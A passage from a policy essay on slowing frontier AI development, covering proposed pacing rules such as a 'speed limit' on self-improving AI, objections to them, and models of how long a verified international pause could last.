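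It is also still mostly undefined, as IFP leaves open which activities to include. IFP also says that near-term policies should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. An activity inside a company is harder to observe than a building full of chips, so the rule would need auditors with access to staff, code and internal experiments.

### Slowing AI development to gain time

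If the mechanisms can't be ready sooner, slowing AI development might keep the assumptions behind them valid for longer. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by the time of IFP's report. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

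The letter *Pacing the Frontier (2026)* asks for the option to slow down, though it does not ask anyone to do so yet. It says the world currently lacks the technical and governance tools to use that option.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slower pace now. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

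Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Suppose that a company produces a new frontier model every six months, so that six appear during the three years it takes to design a chip. Waiting 14 days for each model would gain at most 84 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would gain at most 12 to 18 months. The gain could be smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

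A year or so would be enough to set up location checks, a chip register and perhaps firmware licences, but not for new circuits to spread. A deeper slowdown would help new circuits too. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 20-fold, instead of 420-fold, during the five and a half years it takes to build and spread a new chip feature. The run on 20,000 H100s would then need about 1,000 of them at the end instead of 48, and an inspector has some chance of noticing 1,000.

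### Objections to slowing down

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate and that developers need to stop. Given the arithmetic above, it is hard to disagree with him about the 14 days. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and says it may grow, but Anthropic chose a figure less than a quarter of the minimum it recommends for everyone.

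Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is proposing the slowdown. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower one, and Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. This is a good reason to want legislation and outside evaluators, which Amodei also asks for, but a weak reason to think that slowing down is a mistake.

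David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies with many small custom models cannot. A compute threshold would address this objection by exempting small models, but the exemption gets more dangerous every year as models below the threshold become more capable.

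IFP stresses that slower AI progress could delay cures and economic growth, so it would redirect chips towards existing uses instead of leaving them idle.

### Does a slowdown need the missing verification?

A domestic slowdown mostly does not require new hardware. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on the pace of AI development, and they need only an office and access to internal data. METR has already worked inside Anthropic and measured how fast its models were improving, which is roughly what enforcing a limit on pace would require. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a US law would cover much of it.

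*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a foreign rival that starts six months behind. If the leader halts, the rival takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Scher and Thiergart allow about the same time for setting up a register and chip counts, so a leader could in theory stop first and verify later. But the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. It also leaves no time for negotiation, which took six years for the INF Treaty.

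A milder domestic rule can backfire in this model. Amodei proposes a delay before new AI models are allowed to help with research. This lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe. But if the follower keeps racing, it raises the world's risk, because the delay comes late in the race and lets the follower catch up when both have very capable systems. I would not put much weight on a result from one calibration, but it is a reason to keep the chip controls. Amodei wants to keep them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also asks Congress to pass the three chip bills now before it, including the Chip Security Act.

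The longer a pause by both countries lasts, the more it needs verification. Compute keeps growing while research stops, so a country that cheated would take less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than a country gains from the agreement. The agreement can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it never starts if monitoring costs twice as much.

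The exact number of months depends on invented payoffs, but the direction of the result seems right. Even 31.8 months is shorter than a three-year chip design cycle, so a mechanism whose design began on the first day of the pause would arrive after the agreement had stopped being worth keeping. The AI Futures Project's plan, which Gan uses as a test case, allows more time. The United States and China would agree in 2029 and pause in 2035, and six years is just enough for a new chip feature to spread. But the planned pause lasts five years, nearly twice as long as Gan's model supports even if monitoring cost half as much. An agreement that also limited chip production would stay worth keeping for longer.

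Counting chips isn't enough on its own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because progress in one would offset limits on another. The paper lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and several involve watching people instead of machines, which makes them quicker to set up but easier to abuse.

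So the leading companies can begin a short slowdown without new hardware, but a long slowdown between rival states needs verification systems, and work on those has to start beforehand. IFP recommends that a consortium of government and industry build these systems, with prizes, shared hardware for testing and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that would co-lead the consortium. That budget would cover all of the agency's work and is less than 0.01% of the industry's annual spending on AI chips and data centres.
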